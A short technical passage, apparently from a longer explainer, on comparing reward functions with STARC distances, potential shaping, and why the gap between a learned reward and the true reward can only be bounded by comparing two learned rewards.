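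General MDP rewards need more preparation before they can be compared, because potential shaping can make two rewards look very different even when they lead to the same decisions. STARC, a family of reward distances from 2023, first removes shaping and S′-redistribution, then puts the rewards on a common scale and measures how far apart they are. The distance depends on the environment's dynamics because they determine what counts as redistribution. The true and reversed rewards are at distance zero before the bridge repair but not after it, so a small distance in one environment doesn't guarantee a small distance in another.

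The larger problem is that calculating these distances, like calculating regret, requires the true reward, so the robot's engineers can't calculate the 8.1 degrees. They can only measure the angle between two learned rewards, such as rewards learned from two sets of demonstrations by the same person. If those rewards are 20 degrees apart, at least one must be 10 degrees or more from the true reward. If they agree, they could be correct or share the same error.
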